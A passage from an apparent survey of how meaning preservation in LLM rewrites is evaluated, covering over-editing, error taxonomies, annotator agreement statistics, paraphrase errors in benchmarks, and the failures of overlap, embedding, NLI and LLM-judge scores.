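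But the full "minimal" prompt was an instruction to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which permits changing every sentence. Claude's revisions had a higher divergence under this prompt than when it was simply told to revise the essay (0.57 against 0.48). These results therefore aren't evidence that models ignore requests for small changes, although Karpo and Chernodub's tests of grammar correction do show models over-editing.

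The grammar prompt was narrow, and the models changed the essays much less when given it. Without the expert's comments, the three models shifted the essays' embeddings by only 0.010 to 0.013. With the comments, the shift was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so some of the extra shift may have come from the models following advice to change the argument.

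An embedding also moves when only the style changes, and replacing "car" with "vehicle" raises the word divergence without affecting the argument. The models moved the essays in a common direction, but neither measure can show whether this reflects a shared stance on self-driving cars or just a shared tendency toward formal prose.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America isn't ready for self-driving cars. When asked for a grammar edit, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion, so the paragraph no longer makes sense. Claude also dropped "perhaps" and added that America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. A good checker should catch the reversal, which is a premise contradiction, but the missing "perhaps" is harder to notice.

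A change of emphasis is even harder to detect. Another student listed four arguments for self-driving cars and four against, then concluded in favour of them. GPT-5-mini's general revision kept the conclusion and most of the arguments for the cars, but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs careful development and regulation. It dropped the student's worry about the profits of other industries. No sentence in the revision contradicts the draft, and both versions take the same stance, but the revision mostly promotes the cars instead of weighing both sides as the student did.

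A revision, unlike a summary, has room for the arguments on both sides, so a checker could compare how many of the source's arguments survive on each. This check would miss a revision that kept every objection but moved them all into one subordinate clause. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count, so the rate at which models change an essay's stance remains unknown.

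### Effects on claim verification

Rewording can also affect software that checks the text later. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* tested 11 open models on scientific claims that one language model had rewritten. Each claim appeared twice, once with a table or figure that supported it and once with an altered version of that table or figure that refuted it. The models checked each claim ten times, and their confidence in it was measured as the share of "supported" verdicts.

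Fixing the grammar or improving the flow had little effect on the models' confidence. Asking for a more cautious tone made all 11 models more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted, raising their average confidence in those claims by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model. Inserting a single cautious word, such as "approximately" or "seemingly", raised it by 0.01 to 0.04.

Part of this shift is reasonable. "About 30%" is true of more tables than "30%", so a model should accept the hedged claim more readily. But excluding rewrites that put a hedge just before a number or comparison hardly changed the shift for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B (0.044 instead of 0.045), so other cautious wording must have contributed too.

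Requests for wording that would impress reviewers tended to lower the models' confidence in supported claims, by up to 0.065, although the change was significant for only six of the 11 models. The drop is partly reasonable, because "markedly declines" requires more evidence than "declines".

Accuracy stayed about the same for most models, and the researchers conclude that claim verification is robust to rewriting. Individual verdicts were less stable. After cautious rewriting, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its verdict on 13.5% of the claims with supporting evidence and 11.8% of those with refuting evidence. Its overall score rose only slightly because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because the models' answers vary from run to run, and the study doesn't report how often verdicts changed when the claims weren't rewritten.

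Whether an edit preserves meaning also depends on the definition of meaning. The study's guidelines for human annotators treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as having the same factual meaning, because no table could support one and refute the other. Belem and colleagues would count changing one to the other as certainty distortion.

The largest changes in Qwen3-VL-8B's verdicts included both losses and gains in accuracy. One claim was that vanilla LLaMA-2-70B "excelled in Writing" but that further training led to a decline. In the rewrite, LLaMA-2-70B "attains peak performance" and its scores then "markedly decline". The evidence supported the original claim, and Qwen3-VL-8B judged it supported in nine of ten verdicts, but it judged the rewrite supported in none. For a claim about bacteria in clinical samples, cautious wording raised the number of correct verdicts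 from zero to nine.

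## How people label errors and how far they agree

Someone might paraphrase "I failed my driving test on Tuesday because I still can't parallel park" as "I still can't parallel park." This leaves out the failed test, but none of the four classes from the 2022 study covers the error, because the paraphrase doesn't contradict the source or itself, invents nothing, and changes more than a few words. The four classes also don't cover bad grammar, repetition or a change of emphasis. Most fuller schemes cover omissions, but few have a clear class for a rewrite that changes too little.

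### The four classes and some fuller schemes

*Dancing Between Success and Failure* (Heineman, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes SALSA, a scheme that sorts the edits in a simplification into 21 types, including good edits as well as errors. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) defines 14 types of error for the same task. HAD, an error detector built by Xu and colleagues, has 11 classes and applies to many kinds of writing.

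*Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2023) merges 15 earlier error schemes, ten of them for machine translation. The resulting taxonomy classifies errors by the repair they need. An omission is fixed by adding something, an addition by removing something, and a substitution by replacing something. Huidrom and Belz had not yet tested the taxonomy on real texts.

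The table matches each error with the closest class in each scheme.

| Error | Four classes | SALSA | Consensus taxonomy | Simplification taxonomy | HAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little change | Insubstantial edit | Trivial change (not an error) | Should not be verbatim | None | Task requirement inconsistency |
| Conflict with the source | Premise contradiction | Contradiction | Substitution | Faithfulness hallucination | Contradiction with input content |
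| Conflict within the rewrite | Self-contradiction | Contradiction | None | Contradiction | Contradiction within output content |
| Unsupported addition | Hallucination | Bad elaboration | Addition | Factuality hallucination, topic shift or out-of-scope generation | Baseless information |
| Omission | None | Bad deletion | Omission | Loss of informative content | Information omission |
| Bad grammar | None | A separate question | None | Syntax error, or punctuation and grammar error | None |

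None of the schemes has a class specifically for wrong emphasis. The closest is the consensus taxonomy's class for errors that reordering the text would fix.

The four classes don't include omissions, which is a serious gap. Vendeville and colleagues collected 2,659 annotations of simplified scientific sentences, and the most common error was the loss of important content, at 20%. Self-contradictions made up only 0.9%. The simplifications came from systems entered in a 2024 competition, so current models may have different rates.

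In *Error Types in Transformer-Based Paraphrasing Models*, Berro, Benatallah and colleagues (2024) developed a taxonomy specifically for paraphrases. They labelled 5,880 paraphrases with error types and explanations. They give repetition and grammar as examples of common errors, neither of which fits the four classes.

The fuller schemes are worse at identifying rewrites that change too little. SALSA's "trivial change" label covers edits such as inserting "the", but a verbatim copy has no edits to label. HAD's "task requirement inconsistency" category would include a rewrite that was supposed to sound positive but is still negative. It would also include a summary that is too long, so the category's total wouldn't show how often a model changed too little.

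The simplification taxonomy is inconsistent on this point. It describes out-of-scope generation as facts that are "new and not important", but its formula is

F_gen \ F_imp

which means all the facts in the rewrite except the important ones. This includes unimportant details copied from the source. A verbatim copy of a long-winded sentence is therefore an error according to the formula but not according to the description.

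*Investigating the use of Paraphrase Generation for Question Reformulation* (2022) does count insubstantial edits, by separating trivial paraphrases of questions from adequate and inadequate ones. A paraphrase is trivial if it is identical to the source or makes a tiny substitution, such as "What" for "Which".

The same word can also mean different things in different schemes. "Contradiction" in the simplification taxonomy means only self-contradiction, while a "hallucination" in HAD can be an omission or the wrong tone. Huidrom and Belz avoid "hallucination" because it is associated with mental illness.

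Even a simple error can be hard to classify. Suppose a simplification of the driving-test sentence adds "my instructor says I'm nearly there". The best available label in the simplification taxonomy is out-of-scope generation, which includes continuing the source with more information. The addition isn't a faithfulness hallucination, because it doesn't contradict the source, or a factuality hallucination, because it doesn't contradict general knowledge.

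### Choices in designing a scheme

Whole-text ratings, such as the 1-to-5 scores in the reframing study, are quick to collect but don't show what went wrong. In SALSA, annotators instead mark each edit. They judged 16% of the models' edits to be errors, compared with 6% of human writers'. Heineman and colleagues also argue that schemes that count only errors favour bland rewrites over creative ones with minor faults.

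Marking spans takes longer, especially in whole documents, and Vendeville and colleagues labeled whole simplifications instead. Omissions are also awkward to mark because the missing words aren't in the rewrite. Huidrom and Belz mark the missing words in the source and an empty span in the rewrite where they should have appeared.

Labeling schemes also differ in whether a text can have more than one label. HAD assigns one label to each output, which keeps the totals simple but hides any second error. Vendeville and colleagues allow several labels, but their classes overlap. One of their source texts says that aspirin made heart attacks less likely for patients over 50 but didn't help younger ones. They use its simplification, "It reduces the risk of heart attack", as an example of both overgeneralization and loss of content. Adding the class totals would therefore count some errors twice.

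Severity ratings keep a missing adjective from counting as much as a wrong dose. SALSA uses three severity levels, and the consensus taxonomy uses two. But severity depends on the reader. In one SALSA example, a human simplification removed "director" before the name Samuel Fuller. Some annotators called this a bad deletion, and others thought it was fine. Readers who know who Fuller is don't need the word. Bad deletions made up 35% of the errors in the human simplifications, so disagreements like this could noticeably change the measured error rate for human writers.

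Annotators need the source to find omissions, unsupported additions and contradictions of the source, but they can find bad grammar and self-contradictions without it. An annotator who reads the source first may not notice that the rewrite is unclear, because they already know what it is supposed to mean. A sensible procedure is to read the rewrite alone, record any errors, and then compare it with the source.

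Paraphrases are also harder to judge when the source text is unclear. One question in *Investigating the use of Paraphrase Generation for Question Reformulation* was "who concept for studied by of materials science?" The annotator had to guess what this question meant before judging a paraphrase of it.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. It can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each label a random 96% of paraphrases as equivalent to their sources, they will agree on about 92% of the paraphrases.

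Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator used each label just as often but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In this invented example, Anna and Ben each judge two sets of 100 paraphrases.

| | Mostly good paraphrases | Half good, half bad |
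|---|---|---|
| Both say "equivalent" | 93 | 47 |
| Only Anna says "equivalent" | 3 | 3 |
| Only Ben says "equivalent" | 3 | 3 |
| Both say "not equivalent" | 1 | 47 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.3% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |

For the mostly good set, kappa is (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22. It is low because Anna and Ben rejected seven paraphrases between them but agreed on only one. They agree that the set is mostly good, which may be all a benchmark's users need to know, but not on which paraphrases to remove.

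Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can count large differences on a scale more heavily than small ones. For Anna and Ben, it gives almost the same results as kappa. Fleiss' kappa is another measure for more than two annotators.

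Raw agreement and kappa also differ in real data. Vendeville and colleagues had five people label 104 simplifications. For information errors, which include both kinds of hallucination, all five agreed on 47% of the texts, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.02. If each person had flagged a random 14% of the texts, all five would have agreed on about 47% of them. For simplification errors, such as lost content, all five agreed on only 25% of the texts, but kappa was higher, at 0.26.

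Some of the disagreement arose because individual annotators were inconsistent. When the same texts appeared twice, two annotators repeated their answers every time, but another did so only 56% of the time.

SALSA's six annotators were trained students, and their agreement depended heavily on the type of edit. Alpha was 0.75 for deletions and 0.66 for splitting a sentence, but 0.15 for substitutions that add information and 0.12 for moving single words. Deciding whether a substitution adds information is harder than noticing that a word has been deleted.

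### Human checks of benchmark paraphrases

Researchers often reword the questions in a benchmark to test whether a model still answers them correctly. The test is fair only if each question keeps its meaning, so some researchers have people check a sample.

In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, from November 2026, 97.3% of the reworded instructions passed after two rounds of checking. All three annotators accepted 289 of the 328, and at least two accepted 324. The researchers then re-examined the 39 on which the annotators disagreed and rejected nine. At least five of those nine had passed the majority vote, so the second check sometimes upheld a single annotator's objection.

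The study doesn't report kappa, but its vote counts give a raw agreement of 92% between pairs of annotators and a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.05. Much like Anna and Ben, the annotators accepted nearly everything but rarely objected to the same items. The wordings they objected to included "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg. These are real but rare synonyms, and the researchers deliberately kept them in the benchmark.

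Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (July 2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report over 92% agreement between people and an automatic filter on about 1,250 pairs of questions. This figure does not measure agreement among the five annotators. Agreement with the filter ranged from 92.4% for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to 98.0% for TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), from the same group, reports agreement of 96.9% to 98.0% on 1,072 pairs. The July study had exactly the same number of pairs for three of its four datasets, so the later paper probably reuses those human judgements, and its figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

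In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged whether each change removed information needed to answer the question. Their raw agreement was 89.2%, and the reported kappa was 0.714. The kappa covers typos, deleted small words, and split or merged words, but not paraphrases.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. If both come from the same yes-or-no labels, the experts must have flagged about a quarter of the questions. But an LLM judge that agreed with the experts 94% of the time flagged only five of 2,400. Perhaps the kappa also covers the type of damage, which the experts recorded separately.

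Romanou and colleagues had three annotators score paraphrases from 1 to 5, and the annotators' agreement, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.781. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. About 98% of the scores were 4 or 5, which would have made kappa unstable, so the researchers added some deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample.

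Adding obvious failures can raise kappa a lot. If Anna and Ben's mostly good set had five more paraphrases that both rejected, their kappa would rise from 0.22 to 0.64, although they would still disagree about the same six. The 0.781 therefore shows that the annotators used the scale similarly, but not that they could agree on subtle faults.

### Why short questions are easier

Short questions raise agreement between annotators because they contain few details and can be compared by their answers. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" have the same answer, so an annotator can ignore small differences in tone. Automatic filters often remove the worst paraphrases before people see them, which raises raw agreement further.

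Longer texts give annotators more to compare, and many of the properties they judge have no clear threshold. Two people can notice that a summary leaves out a sentence but disagree about whether the sentence was important. Agreement was also weak when people compared how certain two texts sounded. High agreement on benchmark questions therefore doesn't mean people would agree as well on whether an edited essay or medical report keeps its meaning.

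Instructions that name the reader and the purpose can help annotators agree. Annotators are more likely to agree on whether a leaflet for patients may omit a drug's chemical name than on whether the name is "important". But whoever writes the instructions then makes some of the judgements, and another team might write them differently.

### How bad paraphrases affect a benchmark

A 3% error rate sounds low, but it can account for all of a two-point drop in a benchmark score. Suppose a model answers 80% of the original questions correctly and 78% of the paraphrased ones. The measured drop is

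D = (1 − e)d + e × a × h

where e is the share of bad paraphrases, d is the drop on the good ones, and a is the model's accuracy on the original questions. The last term, h, is the share of the model's correct answers that become wrong when the paraphrase is bad.

If every bad paraphrase makes a correct answer wrong, h is 1 and the errors alone cause a drop of 0.03 × 80, or 2.4 points. If only half do, they cause a drop of 1.2 points, and the real effect of rewording is about 0.8 points. The true value of h depends on the kind of error, since a question's meaning can change slightly without changing its answer.

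This problem matters for Faghih and colleagues' July study, where average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points. They tested the problem by adding GPT-5 as a second judge and keeping only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. The table shows how often a model answered an original GSM8K question correctly but its majority answer to the paraphrases was wrong, or the reverse.

| Model | One judge | Two judges |
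|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern holds under stricter filtering. It does for the weaker models, but GPT-4.1-mini's inconsistency rate fell by about half. Bad paraphrases may have caused much of its apparent inconsistency, although the stricter set also had fewer paraphrases per question, and the change involves only about 13 questions.

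Errors in paraphrases matter less when the measured effect is large. In the November study, rewording reduced the agents' success rates by 21% to 52%, far more than a 2.7% error rate could explain. But the errors were concentrated in substituted words, and synonyms for objects were also the main cause of the drop. If all nine errors involved objects, the error rate for paraphrases with object synonyms would be about 8%, which is still too low to explain most of the drop.

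Comparisons between models are somewhat safer because every model receives the same bad paraphrases, but some measures magnify the errors. The October study reports how often a model answers all five wordings of a question correctly. If 3% of wordings are bad and the errors are independent, about 14% of sets of five contain at least one bad wording (1 − 0.97⁵). This could affect comparisons between models only two points apart if the models respond differently to the bad wordings.

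Checking a random sample of paraphrases shows how common bad ones are, but it doesn't remove those outside the sample. When the measured drop in accuracy is small, it may be more useful to check the paraphrases on which a model's answer changed from right to wrong, since those create the drop.

### A worked annotation

Suppose a clinic asks a model to simplify this sentence: "The clinic will move to Mill Road on 3 May, and patients over 65 can book free transport by phone." The model writes: "The clinic will move to Mill Road on 5 May. Patients can book free transport by phone."

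The annotator first reads the rewrite alone and finds no grammatical errors or self-contradictions. She then compares each detail with the source and finds that the date is wrong and the age limit is missing. She marks both places and chooses a label for each.

| | Date | Age limit |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "3 May" | "over 65" |
| Rewrite | "5 May" | An empty span after "Patients" |
| Four classes | Premise contradiction | No clear class |
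| Consensus taxonomy | Substitution | Omission |
| Simplification taxonomy | Faithfulness hallucination | Overgeneralization and loss of informative content |
| HAD | Contradiction with input content | Information omission |
| Severity | Major | Major or minor |

The wrong date is a major error because someone with an appointment on 4 May would go to the old building. The missing age limit is harder to rate. One annotator might call it minor because the person who answers the phone can explain the rule, while another might call it major because a 40-year-old could plan a hospital visit around transport she can't use.

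Annotators using the four classes might also disagree about whether the missing age limit is an error. Some would call it a hallucination, because the rewrite seems to offer transport to every patient. Others would find no suitable class and record only the date error. If the scheme allowed only one label per text, most annotators would probably label the date error, and the error count would leave out the age limit.

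## Automatic scores of meaning preservation and how they fail

Suppose the protocol for a drug trial says "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and two models rewrite it:

- **Reversal:** "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness."
- **Faithful rewrite:** "Anyone reporting a tight chest must not be given the trial medication."

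The reversal could seriously harm a patient, but many automatic scores would rate it closer to the source than the faithful rewrite is. The table shows which of the four errors each family of scores can detect.

| Score | Insubstantial edit | Premise contradiction | Self-contradiction | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Near-copies | Rarely | No | Only long additions |
| Embedding similarity | Near-copies | Rarely | No | Only a change of topic |
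| NLI in both directions | No | Usually | As a conflict with the source | Usually |
| Questions or claims | No | If a question or claim covers it | As a conflict with the source | If the questions or claims come from the rewrite |
| LLM judge | If asked | Usually, if the change is large | If asked | Often, but small changes can pass |

### Word overlap

The source has 11 distinct words, and the reversal shares nine of them. The two sentences have 13 distinct words between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 9/13, or 0.69. The faithful rewrite shares only "the" and "chest" with the source, out of 21 distinct words in the two sentences, so its similarity is 2/21, or 0.10.

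BLEU also counts sequences of words, which widens the gap. Seven of the reversal's 10 two-word sequences appear in the source, compared with none of the faithful rewrite's 11.

This pattern is common because people can reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, whereas restating it in fresh words replaces nearly all the original ones. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, the source of the drug instruction, Frias (2026) measured an average overlap of about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements.

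Word overlap is still useful for detecting near-copies, so ParaScore and similar scores include a penalty for them. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording test questions, uses edit distance alongside an LLM judge for the same reason. A judge will correctly rate a near-copy as having the same meaning as its source, but that rating is little evidence that the tool can reword a text without changing its meaning.

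Overlap also works better when it is limited to details that should rarely change. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a check of 91,953 rewritten abstracts that measured how many of each original's numbers and capitalized terms reappeared. This check would catch a rewrite that changed the date of a clinic's move from 3 May to 5 May, but it would miss the reversed drug instruction, which has no numbers or names.

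### Embedding similarity

A sentence embedding represents the whole text at once, so a single changed word may have little effect on it. BERTScore keeps the tokens separate but then averages over them. If the source has tokens x and the rewrite has tokens c, it computes

P = average over c of the highest cos(c, x)

R = average over x of the highest cos(c, x)

and combines them as 2PR/(P + R). P falls when the rewrite contains tokens that match nothing in the source, and R falls when the source contains tokens that match nothing in the rewrite.

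Suppose nine of the reversal's 11 words match the source perfectly, and "administer" and "to" each have a best-match similarity of 0.7. P is then (9 + 1.4)/11, or 0.95. If the same sentence appears in an otherwise unchanged 200-word page, P is about 0.997. These similarities are made up, but they show why a serious error affects the score less as the text gets longer.

Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, tested this on Quebec statutes. He made 373 small edits that change what the law requires, such as replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), and then calculated

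margin = (score of identical pair − score of edited pair) / (score of identical pair − score of unrelated pair)

A margin of 0 means that the edited law scores the same as an identical copy of the original, and 1 means that it scores the same as an unrelated sentence. The table shows average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Score | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
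| BERTScore (one French version) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| LaBSE, a sentence embedding | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| NLI in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |

All seven embedding scores that Baral tested, including the versions of BERTScore, were always higher for the identical sentence than for the edited one, but the differences were too small to be useful. An ordinary paraphrase could easily lower the score by more than 0.02.

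Similar problems occur outside law. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, changed only the key fact in correct answers to questions, for example replacing Paris with Madrid. The original and changed answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

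Agreement with human ratings can hide this weakness. Baral also scored GPT-4 Turbo's simplifications of insurance clauses, which five law students had rated. The difference in length between the clause and its simplification correlated with the ratings at 0.64, better than any embedding score (0.48 at most) or NLI (0.40), probably because omissions were the most common error and made the text shorter. Length doesn't measure meaning, and its margin on the edited statutes was only 0.011.

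### A deployed check that flagged nothing

Frias tested a working system's check for changes of meaning in rewritten instructions. The check flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It approved all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also approved all 56 edits that changed the meaning, including a reversal of the drug instruction, which scored 0.96.

The threshold was much too low, since even the lowest-scoring bad edit had a cosine of 0.83. But a higher threshold would barely have helped. Even when Frias used the correct labels to choose the best threshold, balanced accuracy was at most 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad edits flagged and the share of good ones approved, so a check that approves everything scores 0.5. The check was worst at detecting changes from "must" to "should" and changes of quantity.

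To find out whether embeddings miss reversals or are only distracted by shared words, Frias built a set of pairs that crosses meaning with overlap. Here is the design applied to the drug instruction, with invented rewrites:

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Withhold the trial drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" | "Anyone reporting a tight chest must not be given the trial medication" |
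| Opposite meaning | "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" | "People whose chests feel tight should still get their medication" |

Frias reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal, with a tie counted as half. With ten of each, there are 100 comparisons, and an AUROC of 0.90 means that the faithful rewrite scores higher in 90 of them, counting ties the same way. A score unrelated to meaning has an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that is always higher for the reversal has an AUROC of 0.

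Frias tested nine embedding setups on two tasks. When he limited the comparison to reversals that shared many words with the original text and faithful rewrites that shared few, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations. Someone who ran only this test might conclude that embeddings consistently score negated text as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite.

With word overlap held constant, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The most relevant comparison is between reversals and paraphrases that both share many words with the source. On that comparison, the two strongest setups did better, scoring 0.79 to 0.90. Embeddings can therefore contain information about a reversal, but the deployed setup stayed close to chance, at 0.535 on one task and 0.44 on the other.

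A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold, because it only measures ranking. The best cosine threshold for pairs with many shared words differed by 0.11 to 0.56 from the best one for pairs with few. Someone checking a real rewrite could measure the word overlap and adjust the threshold. Frias tried a similar method, which scored 0.75 on one set of texts but 0.533 on a set written separately (0.5 is chance). The two scores were 0.485 and 0.433 with a stronger embedding model, and 0.831 and 0.533 with an NLI classifier in place of the embedding.

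These tests are small, with ten pairs per task in each cell of the design. One annotator labelled the pairs, and one model generated the texts. The best result, 0.90, has a confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00. The separately written set had only ten faithful rewrites, so the NLI classifier's true AUROC there could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. Frias also examined only one deployed system from end to end. The study is good evidence that a similarity threshold needs testing before use, but weak evidence of how often such checks fail elsewhere.

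### NLI in both directions

An NLI classifier should label the reversed drug instruction a contradiction. Baral scored the whole rewrite by taking the lower of two probabilities from the classifier, that the source entails the rewrite and that the rewrite entails the source. This score had by far the largest margin in his test.

A failure from source to rewrite normally means an addition, and the opposite failure an omission, but a rule with a condition can reverse this:

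| Change to the drug instruction | Source entails rewrite | Rewrite entails source |
|---|---|---|
| Adds "sudden" before "chest tightness" | Yes | No |
| Drops "who reports chest tightness" | No | Yes |

If the drug must be withheld from everyone with chest tightness, it must also be withheld from those with sudden chest tightness. The added word "sudden" so passes the test for invented content, even though the new rule no longer covers someone whose chest tightened gradually. A checker who tests whether each version implies the other will catch the change, but may describe it as an omission.

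NLI classifiers also make mistakes about what a sentence claims. According to *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), a classifier can treat an accusation as fact, or infer from "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip" that the weather was cold. A score based on such a classifier could therefore pass a rewrite that reports a forecast as something that happened.

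Two-way entailment tests can also miss changes to questions. *VWEN* (2026) describes small models for paraphrasing Vietnamese that sometimes turned a question into a statement or answered it. About 60% to 68% of these statements passed a two-way entailment test. A simple check that the output is still a question would catch them.

Automatic scores can also make the opposite error and reject good rewrites. Hoche and colleagues compared correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The average NLI similarity between these answers was only 0.29. Baral's classifier assigned an average entailment probability of just 0.78 to sentences paired with themselves.

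NLI was the best method in Baral's study but no better than chance in part of Frias's. Baral notes that many of his edits resemble the negations and antonyms in NLI training data, which may have made them easy to detect. He also didn't test faithful paraphrases, so his results don't show how many good rewrites the classifier would reject. Frias's test included only a few good rewrites. A failed entailment test is therefore a good reason to check a sentence, but not enough to reject it.

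### Questions and claim-by-claim checks

Question-answering scores compare the rewrite with the source one question at a time. Software generates questions from the rewrite, answers each one from both texts, and compares the answers. The question "What should happen to the study drug if a participant's chest feels tight?" gives "administer it" from the reversed rewrite and "withhold it" from the source. But "Which symptom matters?" gives the same answer from both, so the score depends on which questions the software generates.

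Questions generated from the rewrite can reveal contradictions and additions, but finding omissions requires questions generated from the source. The software also has to recognise that "withhold it" and "do not give it" are the same answer, so it must still judge whether two texts mean the same thing, although the texts are shorter.

Claim-by-claim checks split the rewrite into short statements and look for support for each one in the source. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied six scores to long documents in a similar way. For each sentence s of a summary, they used embeddings to find the K most similar passages d in the source, then calculated

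score(s) = the highest of M(s, d₁), …, M(s, d_K)

where M is the score being tested. The summary's score is the average over its sentences. Taking the highest value makes sense because one supporting passage is normally enough. But if page 3 says that a drug is safe and page 40 says that it is unsafe for children, page 3 alone could give "the drug is safe" a high score.

Mujahid and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the summaries without changing their meaning, for example by simplifying them or replacing words with synonyms. A good score should have stayed about the same, but all six changed to some extent. Several performed badly on logically equivalent negations, such as "not absent" for "present". UniEval, which treats evaluation as answering questions, did so in all three collections of texts. MiniCheck, a classifier that checks one sentence at a time, was the most stable overall but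 still had trouble with these negations, especially in legal texts.

Splitting a text into claims can also change its meaning. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers about animal health, had problems with splitting in 11 of 120 sampled passages, including five where the meaning shifted slightly. Correcting these mistakes barely changed the overall scores. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims improved accuracy when each part came with its own evidence, but made no real difference or reduced accuracy when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

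### LLM judges

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how model judges score small changes. Seven models rated the similarity of paired Wikipedia passages from 0 to 100. The passages in each pair differed in only one sentence, where the researchers had inserted "not", replaced a name, or swapped "and" with "or".

All seven judges penalized negation most and "and"/"or" swaps least, but the size of the penalties varied. The average gap between the two penalties was 37 points for GPT-4o and 5 or 6 points for the three GPT-5.6 models. When the passage was a single sentence, the average score for a negated version ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

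Baral's scores followed a similar pattern. Averaged over 13 scores of different kinds, the margin was 0.333 for removing a negation, 0.069 for swapping "and" with "or", and 0.035 for swapping the insurer with the insured. The margins had little to do with the consequences of each error, since the smallest was for a serious error that makes the customer pay instead of the insurer.

Aksoy and colleagues always negated a sentence by inserting "not", so the judges may have reacted to the word itself. If so, they would be more lenient toward a reversal that doesn't add "not", such as replacing "withhold" with "administer".

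Longer passages got higher scores. If a judge measured the share of unchanged sentences, a passage of k sentences with one altered would score 100(k − 1)/k, or about 95 for 19 sentences. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one sentence negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. Approving every rewrite that scores at least 90 would therefore produce very different results with the two models.

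GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores are reasonable as measures of similarity, because passages that differ in one sentence are similar. But one reversed instruction can harm a patient even if the 18 sentences around it are accurate, so asking for a similarity score is a poor way to look for a single error.

The position of the changed sentence mattered less. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalized changes in the first half of a passage more than changes in the second half, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively. For the other models, the difference was at most about one point. Judges usually penalized a change less when the surrounding sentences came from an unrelated article, perhaps because those sentences didn't conflict with the changed one.

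The judge's instructions can matter more than either. Gemma 4's average score for negated passages rose from 81 to 91 when the researchers removed the descriptions of what different scores meant. It fell to 64 under a rubric that gave more weight to equivalence and less to a shared topic. In Baral's test, the judge had to deduct one point out of ten for each legal error, so clauses with their legal effect reversed still averaged 6.7. The margin rose from 0.42 to 0.69 with simpler instructions that didn't list error types.

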